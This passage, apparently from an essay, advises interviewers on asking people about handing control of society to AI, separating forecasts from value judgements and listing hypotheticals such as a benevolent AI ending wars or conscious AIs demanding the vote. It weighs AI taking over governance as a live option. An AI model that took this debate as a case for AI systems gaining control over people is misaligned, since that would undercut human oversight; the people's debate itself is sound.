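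Others refuse the question and say, "That will never happen." This answer is often sincere, though it may be an evasion. The interviewer can accept it as a forecast and ask whether the outcome would be bad if it did happen. If the person still declines to answer, the interviewer has learned nothing about their values and shouldn't guess.

Some people accept the stipulation aloud but don't believe it, which is harder to notice. When asked about an AI that is certain to be kind, they may still imagine it eventually turning on people, as AIs do in most films. Their objection then looks like a value judgement but depends on a forecast. The best way to find out is to ask them afterwards what they were picturing.

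An interviewer can also use a conditional question as a trap. "Would you be at peace with AI wiping out humanity?" is a legitimate question, but a reporter who prints only the "OK" from Richard Sutton's answer omits the condition he attached. An opponent can trap the other side in the same way by asking, "So you would enslave a conscious mind forever?" A fairer interviewer explains the purpose of the question, lets people change details they find unrealistic, accepts "I don't know", and publishes any conditions along with the answer.

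### Asking people who want humans to stay in charge

People who oppose handover should answer equally hard questions, because they also have both forecasts and values. For example, an interviewer could ask them to suppose that:

1. A certainly benevolent AI would prevent all wars, while human governments would go on fighting wars that kill ten million people a century.
2. Humans can stay in charge only if one government controls every powerful AI.
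3. Conscious AIs outnumber humans by a thousand to one and ask for the vote.
4. Humans can stay in charge only by never building superintelligence, and people go on dying of diseases it could have cured.

In each case, the question is whether someone would still want humans to rule. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have in effect said that they would in the fourth case. Someone who would give up control in the first case values self-government but thinks peace can outweigh it. Someone who would keep control in that case can say whether a hundred million deaths a century would change their mind.

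The interviewer should ask supporters of handover the reverse of the first question, which is whether they would still choose the AI if humans would govern exactly as well. Anyone who would then keep humans in charge supports handover because of a forecast about who will govern better, and could change sides if human governments improved enough. Anyone who would still choose the AI must have another reason for preferring it, and the interviewer can ask what it is.
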